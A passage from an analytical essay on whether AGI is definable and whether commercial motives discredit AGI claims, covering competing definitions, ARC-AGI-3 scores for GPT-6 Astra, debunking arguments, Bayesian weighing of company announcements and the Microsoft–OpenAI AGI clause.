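| Hearing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The scoring rewards breadth. A model that proves famous theorems can earn at most ten points for mathematics, the same as GPT-5, and its extra mathematical ability cannot make up for a poor memory.

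Profit plays no part in this definition. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly reject Microsoft and OpenAI's $100 billion threshold, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions. The thirty-three authors include Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the industry's best-known critics. A definition endorsed by people who disagree so much about the industry is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch. It also placed the leading model of the day little more than halfway to AGI, a result the company selling that model would have had little reason to advertise.

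The score is less objective than a percentage makes it look. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but have people grade the models by hand, so different graders may give different totals. They concede that other weights would be reasonable and that their examples are specific to English. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the underlying theory is a good anchor because the people proposing the definition cannot revise it. But they can still choose how to adapt human tests to machines, how to treat memory, and how to combine the marks. It is also unclear whether a system may wait for instructions or has to act by itself.

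Few people seem to have scored newer models against the definition. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The definition can provide an independent check on a company's claim to have built AGI only if someone outside the company scores its system.

### One machine and two verdicts

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent overall and still score zero on long-term memory storage, a condition they compare to amnesia. Such a system could reason, write, see and hear as well as a highly proficient adult and learn a new card game in an afternoon, but the next morning it would have no record of having played.

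Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the machine is not AGI, because it scores 90 and AGI requires 100.

Suppose another tester applies the levels of Morris and colleagues. She draws up a hundred mental tasks and sets the pass mark at 90. The machine matches the median skilled adult on 93 and fails the other seven, which all depend on remembering something from an earlier day. She also counts the card game as learning a new skill, so she classes the machine as a competent AGI.

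The two testers agree on all the facts about what the machine can do and what it forgets, and each has applied a definition correctly. They disagree only about whether one serious gap disqualifies the machine. If the second tester required learning to last beyond a day, she would reach the first tester's verdict. Morris and colleagues leave that decision open.

OpenAI's definition would require different evidence again, about how much paid work a person could do after forgetting everything each night. A translator with good notes might manage, but a social worker who had to get to know every family again each day would not.

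These different verdicts do not make the concepts incoherent. An American ton is 2,000 pounds and a British ton is 2,240, so a cargo of 2,100 pounds is more than a ton in one system and less in the other. Weight is still a clear concept, although a merchant who orders "a ton" should specify which. The comparison is limited because arithmetic converts one ton into the other, but no calculation converts a score of 90 into a level on Google DeepMind's scale. The definitions measure different things that have usually occurred together in people. A person who writes and reasons well can nearly always remember yesterday, so until recently there was little need to decide which of these abilities mattered most.

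The claim that AGI is incoherent is therefore too strong if it means that no version of AGI is definite enough to measure. It is much more convincing when the term is used without a definition. Investors learn very little from a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 until the forecaster defines AGI. The definition is most useful if it is chosen before the results are known, because otherwise a company can wait to see which test its model passes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six traps, including the illusion of consensus. That illusion is a real danger here, but stating a definition removes it without requiring anyone to give up AGI as a goal.

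### The claim that general intelligence is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics. They argue that large language models are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They use a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think people can still recognise clear cases, such as that a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

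Chen and his three co-authors argue mainly that fairness requires people to judge machines' intelligence as they judge each other's, by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They also drop several requirements that no individual person meets. According to Johnson, who described the commentary for the University of California, a general intelligence need not be perfect, master every subject, resemble a human mind or surpass one. It need not be profitable either, and they think industry leaders have distorted the question by setting commercial standards.

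Chen and his co-authors then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires ordinary literacy and conversation, and in one March 2025 experiment people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 percent of the time. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. They say leading models have met both tiers' requirements. The top tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and his co-authors do not think general intelligence depends on it, because very few people make such discoveries. Models have since solved famous problems in mathematics, which makes the argument about ability considerably stronger than it was in February.

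The commentary appeared four months after Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 57 percent, and the two papers are a real case of the two testers. Chen and his co-authors ask whether a model has enough breadth and depth to be classed with people rather than calculators. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether it has every major ability of an educated adult, so a model with no lasting memory can pass the first test and fail the second.

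The authors do not always keep to their own definition. Daniel Story pointed out in a comment on Daily Nous that they define general intelligence by human tasks, but call it "anthropocentric bias" when critics say that some of those tasks need a body. Their example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and a synthetic voice, shows that a person can be brilliant without moving much, but not that controlling movement isn't a cognitive task. They could avoid the problem by explicitly excluding physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that the authors slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

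Salvaggio considers the method itself circular when applied to models designed to sound thoughtful. He traces the commentary's argument to functionalism, which he describes as the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He tentatively describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible and can raise a doubt and settle it. He asks how well a model would have to function to behave as if it had felt a police baton in its back.

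A model cannot testify to being beaten, but a scholar who has never been beaten can still write a good study of police violence by examining records and interviewing people who have, and that study is the cognitive task. Nobody can prove that other people have the inner state Salvaggio describes, a difficulty he partly acknowledges. He is more persuasive when he worries that people who hear the word "AGI" will assume that a machine knows what it knows, and will trust it with decisions that need judgment. To prevent that, the full table of a model's scores for ten abilities would be more useful than a statement that it is or is not AGI.

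The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the same kind of objection on Daily Nous with a thought experiment. An enormous look-up table could in principle contain a good reply to anything a person might type. It would pass any written test, but only the people who filled it in would be intelligent. Maudlin adds that where an answer comes from is also evidence. A glance is a good way to recognise fruit in a shop, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations.

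The thought experiment does show that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent. It is less helpful in explaining a new proof, because nobody could have put the proof in the table before somebody had found it. If no person had found it, it makes little sense to credit the programmers.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) proposed a stricter standard. He argued that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence. To establish AGI, researchers would need evidence of behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain. But by that standard, humans would have no general intelligence if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely.

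Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus focus more on performance in their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and his co-authors have replaced that meaning with success on tests. Companies can train models for well-known tests, and high scores may then collapse when the conditions change slightly. In an experiment they describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lose confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident verdicts.

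That experiment exposes a serious weakness, and a good definition should account for it. Their history is less reliable. They object to recent definitions based on useful work, but Gubrud's original 1997 definition was already about machines that could take over human work. They reject definitions based on behaviour, yet they cite Legg and Hutter's formula as the classic standard, and it counts only the rewards an agent earns and puts no limits on its inner workings. They also dismissed AI's early successes with open mathematical problems as recombinations of known methods applied to sometimes obscure questions. The results of late 2026 have made the point about obscurity out of date.

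### Testing GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that AGI had arrived, but neither gave a definition. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) checks the claim by assessing OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra against tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. The society is a scholarly body with its own conference and journal, so it has an interest in AGI as a field, but no obvious interest in OpenAI's sales.

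The society found no generally accepted test for AGI. Proposed tests include Turing's imitation game, Wozniak's test of making a cup of coffee, and an employment test by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. For some of the older tests, the society had results only from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

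The available results were uneven. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematical problems, but 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it.

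The most discussed result came from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, took its own measurements of Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple connection and lets it carry forward only the notes it selects. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders cannot read, and condenses long exchanges so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra's better result also cost less, $19,000 rather than $26,000, presumably because the model did not have to repeat its earlier reasoning.

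It is a little like an exam in which one candidate may keep her working and another has to hand it in after every question, apart from a page of notes. OpenAI had already argued for letting models keep their working. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game under these conditions, when no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI gave the 99.9 percent figure in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

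The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is an overstatement, because the harness preserved the model's own reasoning and contained no instructions on how to play. The standard score is better for comparing models on equal terms, while the higher score may be a better guide to what customers can get from this one. The 37-point difference also shows how much depends on memory, on which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero. They warned that developers can hide this weakness by letting a model reread a long record of its work, which they expect to fail on tasks lasting days or weeks. ARC-AGI-3 does not test memory over such periods, so even a score of 99.9 percent cannot show whether a model has it.

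Neither score proves AGI, and ARC Prize cautions against treating even a perfect score as proof. But defenders of the concept want tests like this one, in which an organisation other than the developer set the tasks, ran the model and published both scores, including the one less flattering to OpenAI. ARC Prize had also published very low scores when models were weak. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's model and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's.

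By December the best models had little room left to improve on the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the harness that preserves its reasoning. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's separate competition for programs that run offline, with 72.56 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard using an open model and a single graphics processor. Its agents kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had ruled out, to consult later. These scores come from different sets of games and are not directly comparable with Astra's, but they suggest that good record-keeping can help a much smaller model score well.

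*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an article by the consultancy Forrester, calls Astra "competent AGI", the phrase Morris and colleagues use for level 2 of Google DeepMind's scale. But Forrester means a system that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, whereas Morris and colleagues mean one that matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. A system that met only Forrester's standard could still be narrow on Google DeepMind's scale. Forrester sells advice on AGI, and its article invites clients to book a session. But the company published its criteria in August 2025, so it could not have written them to fit Astra.

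## Whether a motive for a belief counts against the belief

Forrester makes money from companies' interest in AGI, but its criteria for AGI may still be good. Similarly, showing that a company gains when people believe in AGI may explain why its staff promote the belief, but it does not show that the belief is false or that the concept makes no sense.

Someone who judges a belief false because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, uses Karl Marx as an example. According to one medical hypothesis, Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the hypothesis were true, it would not count against his theory. To reject the theory, a reader would have to find something wrong with the reasons Marx gave for it.

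Kahane complains that writers in some of the humanities and social sciences make a surprising guess about where a view comes from, treat it as established, and then regard the view as discredited. But he also thinks the origin of a belief can sometimes remove its justification, and the critics' best answer to the charge of fallacy relies on this.

### Beliefs that people would hold anyway

Someone who decides whether to believe something by tossing a coin may happen to be right, but has no justification, because the coin would have landed the same way whether or not the belief was true. Kahane calls a process like this "off track". Most off-track influences are less random. His example is a doting mother who would admire her son whatever he did.

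A debunking argument uses an influence of this kind to show that someone's belief is unjustified. It has two premises:

- The causal premise: a certain process explains why the person holds the belief.
- The epistemic premise: that process is off track.

Applied to AGI, the argument is that developers believe AGI is near because the belief is profitable, and that the belief would be profitable whether or not AGI were near. If both premises hold, the developers' belief is no evidence that AGI is near.

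The conclusion is only that the developers' belief is unjustified. Leiter Reports (2004), a philosophy blog, connects this point with Edmund Gettier, who showed that a person can have a true belief and a good reason for it without having knowledge. A man who glances at a stopped clock, for instance, may get the right time by luck. The blog argues that a belief with the wrong kind of cause loses some of its standing, and that this supports the suspicion Marx, Nietzsche and Freud recommended. A critic could therefore accept that AGI is near and still say that the companies don't know it.

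The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks. Kahane imagines that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician. His lack of musical talent would then partly explain why he came to believe in relativity, but it would cast no doubt on the theory, because he also had good scientific reasons. A debunking argument works only if the off-track influence leaves no room for good reasons. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, another article on debunking, compares moral beliefs with mathematical ones and warns that a purely scientific account of the causes of either would be incomplete if good reasons also helped to produce them. An account of why a mathematician believes a theorem, for example, should mention the proof.

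An engineer at an AI company may own shares in it, but she also sees new models before the public does. To debunk her belief in AGI completely, critics would have to show that the shares explain all of it. They could start by finding out whether she would lose confidence if the models stopped improving. If she would, her belief responds to evidence, even if other things also affect it.

A belief first held for a bad reason can also gain good reasons later. Kahane distinguishes a person who later looks for good reasons and finds some from one whose search is biased. A founder who went into AI for the money might later study the evidence carefully and decide that AGI is near. Or he might remember every test his models passed and forget the ones they failed. Someone who knew only why he started could not tell which he had done.

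The forum post *AGI Hype* gives a reason to accept the epistemic premise, that the companies' interests are off track. It argues that anyone with a stake in the industry has reason to push governments towards policies about AGI. If AGI never comes, the companies gain from weak rules on matters such as intellectual property. If it does come, the policies will matter less to them, because their current business models will probably stop making sense anyway. If this is right, a company would talk about AGI in either case. But the post only describes a motive, and it would take further evidence to show that any company acted on it.

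A profit motive doesn't always make a forecast less reliable, though. A firm that builds a power station to supply future data centres will lose money if AI stalls, so it has a reason to forecast accurately. A founder who can sell his shares next year has less reason, because he can take his money before anyone knows whether he was right. Critics would do better to look at when people profit than at whether they do.

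Most real cases fall between Marx's skin disease and the coin. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova discusses accusations such as "you just believe that because you are a liberal", and argues that evidence of such an influence only sometimes undermines a belief. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi examines what he calls grey cases, in which learning about an influence causes worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He thinks the worry is then a good reason to try to settle it. For example, the engineer with shares could ask a friend who has none to look at the same results.

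A debunking argument also weakens a belief more when the belief has little other support. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that if evolution would have given us all some attitude even if it were unjustified, the fact that we all have it is no reason to think it justified, and whether it is justified remains an open question. Kahane replies that some beliefs rest only on intuition, so debunking the intuition leaves them with no support. Claims about AGI differ in how much they rely on intuition. Anyone can test whether a model writes working code, so the makers' motives matter little there. A forecast that AGI will bring peace among nations relies much more on the forecaster's intuition, so discrediting that intuition removes most of the case for the forecast.

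### Whether an ideology has to be false

Calling AGI an ideology may seem to avoid these difficulties, since it shifts attention from one person's motives to the effects of widely shared beliefs. *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements* (Haslanger 2017) quotes and examines in detail the definition of ideology that the philosopher Tommie Shelby gives in his work on racism. For Shelby, an ideology is a widely held set of beliefs and implicit judgments that misrepresent important facts about society and "through this distortion" help to create or preserve unjust social relations.

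On Shelby's definition, calling belief in AGI an ideology cannot show that the belief is false, because a critic would first have to show that it misrepresents something. The critic would also have to show that the misrepresentation causes the harm. If a company truthfully announces a new proof, then raises a great deal of money and uses it badly, the announcement is still not ideological. The claim that AGI is inevitable is a better candidate, because it presents as fact a future that depends on decisions firms and governments could make differently.

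Haslanger thinks Shelby gives too large a role to false beliefs. She describes racism as a set of practices, attitudes, social meanings and material conditions that reinforce one another. A similar account of AGI could explain why support for the industry might continue after people stopped believing its promises. For example, a town might widen its roads and train electricians for one data centre. Its officials may then want a second, whatever they think of AGI, because the roads and electricians are already there.

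This approach lets critics object to the arrangements around AGI even if AGI is real and near, but their objection is no longer an argument against the belief that it is.

In *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, Haslanger (2020) also argues that consciousness raising can, under certain conditions, give people a warranted critical view of their situation and a claim on others that carries some weight. Nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, for example, might compare what happens on their wards and find that they share a problem. Haslanger adds that democratic procedures cannot guarantee that everyone with a warranted claim will win, so the nurses would still have to argue their case against, say, patients who want faster diagnoses.

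### Why a benefit is not an explanation

Even if AGI talk benefits developers, that may not be why it exists, just as rain benefits umbrella sellers but doesn't fall for that reason. Critics who make the strong version of the function claim need to show that the benefit explains the talk.

A functional explanation explains something by its effects. Biologists give one when they say that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly.

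The best-known argument about whether social scientists may reason like this was between G. A. Cohen and Jon Elster, two founders of analytical Marxism, a movement that applied the methods of modern philosophy and economics to Marx. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* (2022) describes their exchange. In a 1978 book, Cohen defended Marx's theory of history as a set of functional explanations, in which a society's economic structure lasts as long as it helps the society's productive power to grow and is replaced when it no longer does. Elster objected that such an explanation is acceptable in social science only if someone can say, at least roughly, how the choices of individual people produce the result.

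Elster criticized Marxists who explain events by the "interests of capital" because they "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* quotes him. His example was the claim that capitalists keep a reserve of unemployed workers in order to hold down wages. To do this on purpose, each employer would have to stop hiring while new workers would still bring in more than they cost. But most of the benefit of low wages would go to rival firms, so each employer does better by continuing to hire and letting others hold back.

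Some claims about AGI have the same problem. If talk of AGI persuaded governments to regulate the whole industry more lightly, a company that never mentioned AGI would benefit too. No company therefore has much reason to risk its reputation by talking about AGI, unless it is large enough for its own gain to justify the risk or companies agree to act together. The problem is much smaller for fundraising, because a company that promises AGI can keep the money it raises, so the strong function claim is easier to defend about investment than about lobbying.

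Cohen replied that a functional explanation can be good before anyone knows the mechanism in detail. Darwin's followers in the nineteenth century had an excellent explanation of hollow bones, which genetics later improved. This reply helps critics of AGI only a little. Darwin knew nothing of genes, but he did know of a mechanism, natural selection, in which animals with useful traits leave more offspring. A critic who says only that AGI talk is good for developers offers no comparable mechanism. Cohen said that the mechanism could be either somebody's intention or a selection process like Darwin's.

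Bianchin's *Explaining Ideology* is one attempt to explain the mechanisms behind ideologies in general. It draws partly on work about looping effects, in which the way people describe something changes it. Belief in AGI could work like this. If the belief attracts money and talented engineers to AI, the models improve, which gives people a better reason to believe. The money and talent would then help explain why the belief lasts, but partly by making it more likely to be true.

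### Investors, recruits and marketing

Selection by investors, who may prefer founders who promise AGI, is the closest parallel to natural selection. It could work even if every founder is sincere and none adjusts his views to suit the market. After several rounds of funding, the industry would consist largely of people who believe in AGI, and their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. A researcher could test whether this happened by comparing the funding and survival of start-ups that had similar technology but made different promises.

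Investors don't need to believe in AGI. Someone who doubts it may still buy shares in an AGI company because he expects others to want them later. The promise of AGI then attracts his money without deceiving him, and correcting his beliefs would not stop him.

Hiring could have a similar effect inside a company. People who expect AGI are more likely to apply to a company that is trying to build it, and sceptics may look elsewhere or leave. Kahane describes a suspicion like this about philosophy. Most philosophers think Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that would give its user any pleasant life he liked, is a decisive objection to the view that only pleasure matters. Tim Mulgan pointed out that many undergraduates find the example unconvincing, and that few of these students become philosophers. The consensus may therefore partly reflect who stays in the subject. A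 survey of an AI company's staff has the same weakness unless it also includes people who turned down a job there or resigned.

The most commonly suspected motive is deliberate marketing. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’* (Barfield, 2025) reports that many AI researchers regard company leaders' claims about imminent AGI as marketing spin. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, voices the more specific suspicion that Anthropic published claims about a model without releasing it because it wanted to build excitement before selling shares to the public.

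The researchers' suspicion is weak evidence of a plan, because they can't see into the executives' minds. A difference between what executives tell the public and what they tell each other would be better evidence. If a company publicly predicted AGI within two years while quietly signing ten-year leases on offices for thousands of new human staff, that would suggest its executives doubted the prediction.

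Exciting talk about AI can also spread without anyone planning it. Bender and Hanna mention Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google denied this and fired him for leaking confidential information. The story drew a lot of attention to Google's technology, but Google can hardly have arranged it.

These mechanisms can operate together, but they have different implications for honesty. If marketing explains AGI talk, some of the speakers don't mean what they say, whereas nearly everyone may be sincere if investors and hiring explain it. A critic who accuses sincere speakers of lying will be wrong, even if their testimony is unreliable.

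### What a company's word is worth

When a company has an interest in a claim, its word is usually weaker evidence for that claim, but still evidence. We can use probability theory to calculate how much weaker. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AGI, on some agreed definition, is near. A company that profits from AGI then announces that AGI is near. The reader thinks there is a 95 percent chance the company would say this if it were true, and an 80 percent chance it would say this if it were false.

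In 1,000 situations like this one, AGI would be near in 300, and the company would say so in 285 of those. AGI would not be near in the other 700, but the company would say it was in 560 of them. Of these 845 announcements, 285 would be true, or about 34 percent. An announcement therefore raises the probability that AGI is near by only about four points, from 30 percent.

Next, suppose that the head of a translation agency tells her shareholders that AGI is near and will soon take most of their business. She has a strong reason to keep quiet, so the reader thinks she would say this with probability 0.20 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false. In the 1,000 situations, she says it 60 times when it is true and 35 times when it is false. After hearing her, the reader should put the chance that AGI is near at about 63 percent.

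| What the reader learns | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if it is not | Chance that AGI is near afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 30% |
| The company says "AGI is near" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 34% |
| The agency head says it against her interest | 0.20 | 0.05 | 63% |
| The company does not say it | 0.05 | 0.20 | 10% |

The ratio between the two probabilities determines how strongly a statement counts as evidence. The agency head is four times as likely to say that AGI is near when it is true as when it is false, but the company is only about 1.2 times as likely. The debunking argument in its pure form is that the company is certain to say it in either case, which would make the ratio 1 and leave the reader at 30 percent. In practice, statements against interest are harder to identify, because a remark that seems to hurt the speaker may benefit them in some less obvious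 way.

The company's silence would be more informative than its announcement. If a company that nearly always says AGI is near did not say so, the reader's estimate of the chance that AGI is near should fall from 30 percent to about 10 percent.

The same claim from several companies would be stronger evidence than one company's claim only to the extent that each made its own judgment. With these probabilities, claims from five independent companies would raise the estimate from 30 percent to about 50 percent. Claims from companies that share investors and repeat one another's forecasts would raise it by much less.

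Critics and defenders could agree on the method and still disagree about the 0.80. If a defender put the probability of a false announcement at 0.40, the company's announcement would raise the estimate to about 50 percent. The two sides could check the company's record. If it often announced that an ability was a year away and the ability took five years, the critics' figure is more plausible.

A machine-checked proof is different, because nobody has to take the company's word for it. A program checks every step and gives the same result whether the company or a critic runs it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but outsiders can do that too.

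The company can still choose which results to publish. If it released one proof and didn't disclose a thousand failed attempts, the theorem would still be true, but readders might overestimate the model. Readers need to know about the failures to judge how strongly the proof suggests that AGI is near, and the company may control that information. An outside test such as ARC Prize's leaves less room for such selection.

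### Critics have motives too

Kahane points out that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute. He thinks anyone who uses one against an opponent should at least rule out a similar influence on their own belief first.

Critics of AGI have interests as well. Bender and Hanna are selling a book whose title calls AI a con. Research institutes compete for grants, and a campaigner who wants money for hospitals or the climate has a reason to hope that AGI is a distraction. An academic whose department can't afford to train large models might want large models to be a dead end. These interests aren't only financial. Someone who has spent ten years telling audiences that AGI is nonsense would find it embarrassing to change their mind, as would a founder who had spent ten years promising it.

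The same arithmetic applies to critics. Suppose a well-known critic would say that AGI is not near with probability 0.95 if it is not near and 0.80 if it is. Hearing the critic would lower the reader's estimate that AGI is near from 30 percent to about 27 percent. A reader who heard both the critic and the company would end up back at 30 percent, because the two adjustments cancel.

Critics could answer that the companies have billions of dollars at stake, whereas most books about AI earn very little. The difference is relevant, but the size of a reward is a poor measure of bias, because some people would shade the truth for a small grant while others would not do it for a fortune. A clearer effect of the companies' larger resources is that they can repeat their message far more often. Readers who mistake repetition for new evidence will gradually come to share the companies' view.

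Both sides can avoid this problem by giving reasons that don't depend on anyone's character. A column in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, suggests that AGI talk raises share prices and start-ups' valuations, but it also gives technical reasons for doubt. These include that generative AI made up false information and could not reliably use outside tools such as Wolfram Alpha, a program for calculation. These claims were specific enough for readers to check them now. The one about tools has become outdated, since models are much better at using them. Progress in the models can't make the remark about share prices outdated in the same way, because it doesn't describe what they can do.

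*Against credulous AI hype* likewise makes an argument that doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. If AI companies subsidise their customers' use of the models, revenue is a poor measure of the models' economic value. An accountant could check for such subsidies without having a view on AGI.

### What a successful debunking argument would change

If critics can establish both premises, people should put less trust in what developers say about AGI. This matters because most people have no other way to judge. A member of parliament can't evaluate an unreleased model, so she normally relies on the experts who built it. Once she learns that they would have said much the same whether or not it was true, she has good reason to ask for evidence.

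The burden of proof moves to the company, as it already does for drug manufacturers. Regulators require trial results before a medicine goes on sale, but they don't assume that the medicine is useless or that the manufacturer is lying. A government could similarly refuse to base a tax break or an exemption on a company's forecast of AGI until outsiders had tested its models. It could also publish the financial interests of everyone who advises it about AI, including critics.

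But discounting the company's word doesn't justify planning as if AGI were impossible. In the example, the member of parliament who discounts it goes back to 30 percent, not to zero. A town with a 30 percent chance of a serious flood should build a wall even if the engineer who warned it owns a cement works, though it should ask someone else to check his price.

The debunking argument cannot support the coherence claim, because it assumes that AGI means something definite. A critic cannot estimate how likely a company is to say "AGI is near" when it is false without knowing what would make it false. Critics who think the term has no clear meaning therefore need a different objection. Those who want to show that the company would say it even if it were false must first choose a definition and apply it to every announcement in the company's record.

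## Whether the definition of AGI has followed the money

From 2019, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest backer, contained terms known as the AGI clause, which would have changed who got paid and what rights each company had once OpenAI had built AGI. The two companies dropped these terms in April 2026. The clause is a good test of the function claim because it gave the companies opposite interests in how AGI was defined, and there are dated records of what they did about it.

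If the definition of AGI follows the money, it should change when the companies' interests or bargaining power change, and the new definition should favour the company in the stronger bargaining position. A definition based on science should change when researchers learn something about intelligence.

| Date | Test for AGI | What would change once OpenAI passed it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | None published | Microsoft's licence would not cover the new technology |
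| 2023 (reported in December 2024) | Outperforming people at most valuable work, and being able to earn investors about $100 billion | OpenAI could end certain agreements with Microsoft |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | OpenAI would stop sharing revenue, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its access to research methods |
| February 2026 | As in October 2025 | As in October 2025 |
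| April 2026 | None | Nothing |

### From "pre-AGI technologies" to $100 billion

In July 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to earn it by building a product, because "that would mean changing our focus". Instead, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft was therefore investing $1 billion for access to technology short of AGI, while AGI itself would stay with OpenAI, which a non-profit controlled. Even so, Microsoft (2019) told its readers that the money would help to "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence".

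Under these terms, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because it could then keep its best technology to itself, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration. The decision was also OpenAI's to make, as it later explained that its non-profit board would determine when it had reached AGI. But this advantage was mostly theoretical, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computers, and nothing it had built by 2019 could pass for AGI.

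The 2019 announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level", and more fields than any one person. This was a higher standard than the Charter's of fifteen months earlier, since most paid work doesn't require a world expert. The higher standard suited Microsoft, but there is no evidence that the contract used it.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that companies whose contract depends on AGI need "something a little more concrete" than the Charter's definition. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a more specific definition in 2023. The Information reported in December 2024 that, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors, AGI would require systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

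Many later accounts simplified this. Digital Watch's *AGI linked to profits in Microsoft and OpenAI agreement*, for example, describes AGI as arriving only when OpenAI's systems generate the profits. But the documents required only that the systems be able to generate them, which OpenAI could in principle have claimed years before earning the money. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems had to meet the profit condition in addition to outperforming people at most commercially valuable work.

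$100 billion is an absurd measure of intelligence, but it makes more sense as part of a bargain in which OpenAI's early investors had accepted a limit on their returns. Any returns above that limit were supposed to benefit humanity. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, handing the investors a cheque for their capped return and saying "bye". The $100 billion condition ensured that OpenAI could not part with its investors until it was able to pay them that return.

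The condition favoured Microsoft. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so Microsoft could hope to keep its access for a decade or more. OpenAI would still have gained from an early declaration, if it could have justified one. Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* mentions a 20 percent revenue share and projected revenue of $4 billion for 2024. If the share applied to all of that revenue and would have ended with AGI, an early declaration would have saved OpenAI about $800 million a year.

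Contracts often give ordinary words special meanings. A bank's contract, for example, may define "business day" to exclude Saturday. Microsoft and OpenAI could defend their definition of "AGI" in the same way. But the bank's customers can read its definition, whereas OpenAI kept telling the public that its mission was to build AGI without mentioning that its main commercial agreement defined AGI partly by investors' profits.

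### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

In February 2024, when the $100 billion condition was still secret, Elon Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court. He asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI, and argued that OpenAI therefore had no right to license it to Microsoft. His evidence included the Microsoft researchers' paper on "sparks" of AGI.

Each party's position on whether GPT-4 was AGI matched its interests. Musk now ran a rival company, xAI, and a ruling in his favour would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best model. Microsoft was already selling products based on GPT-4, so it needed the model not to count as AGI. OpenAI might in theory have gained from declaring that GPT-4 was AGI, but it relied on Microsoft's computers and could not risk doing so.

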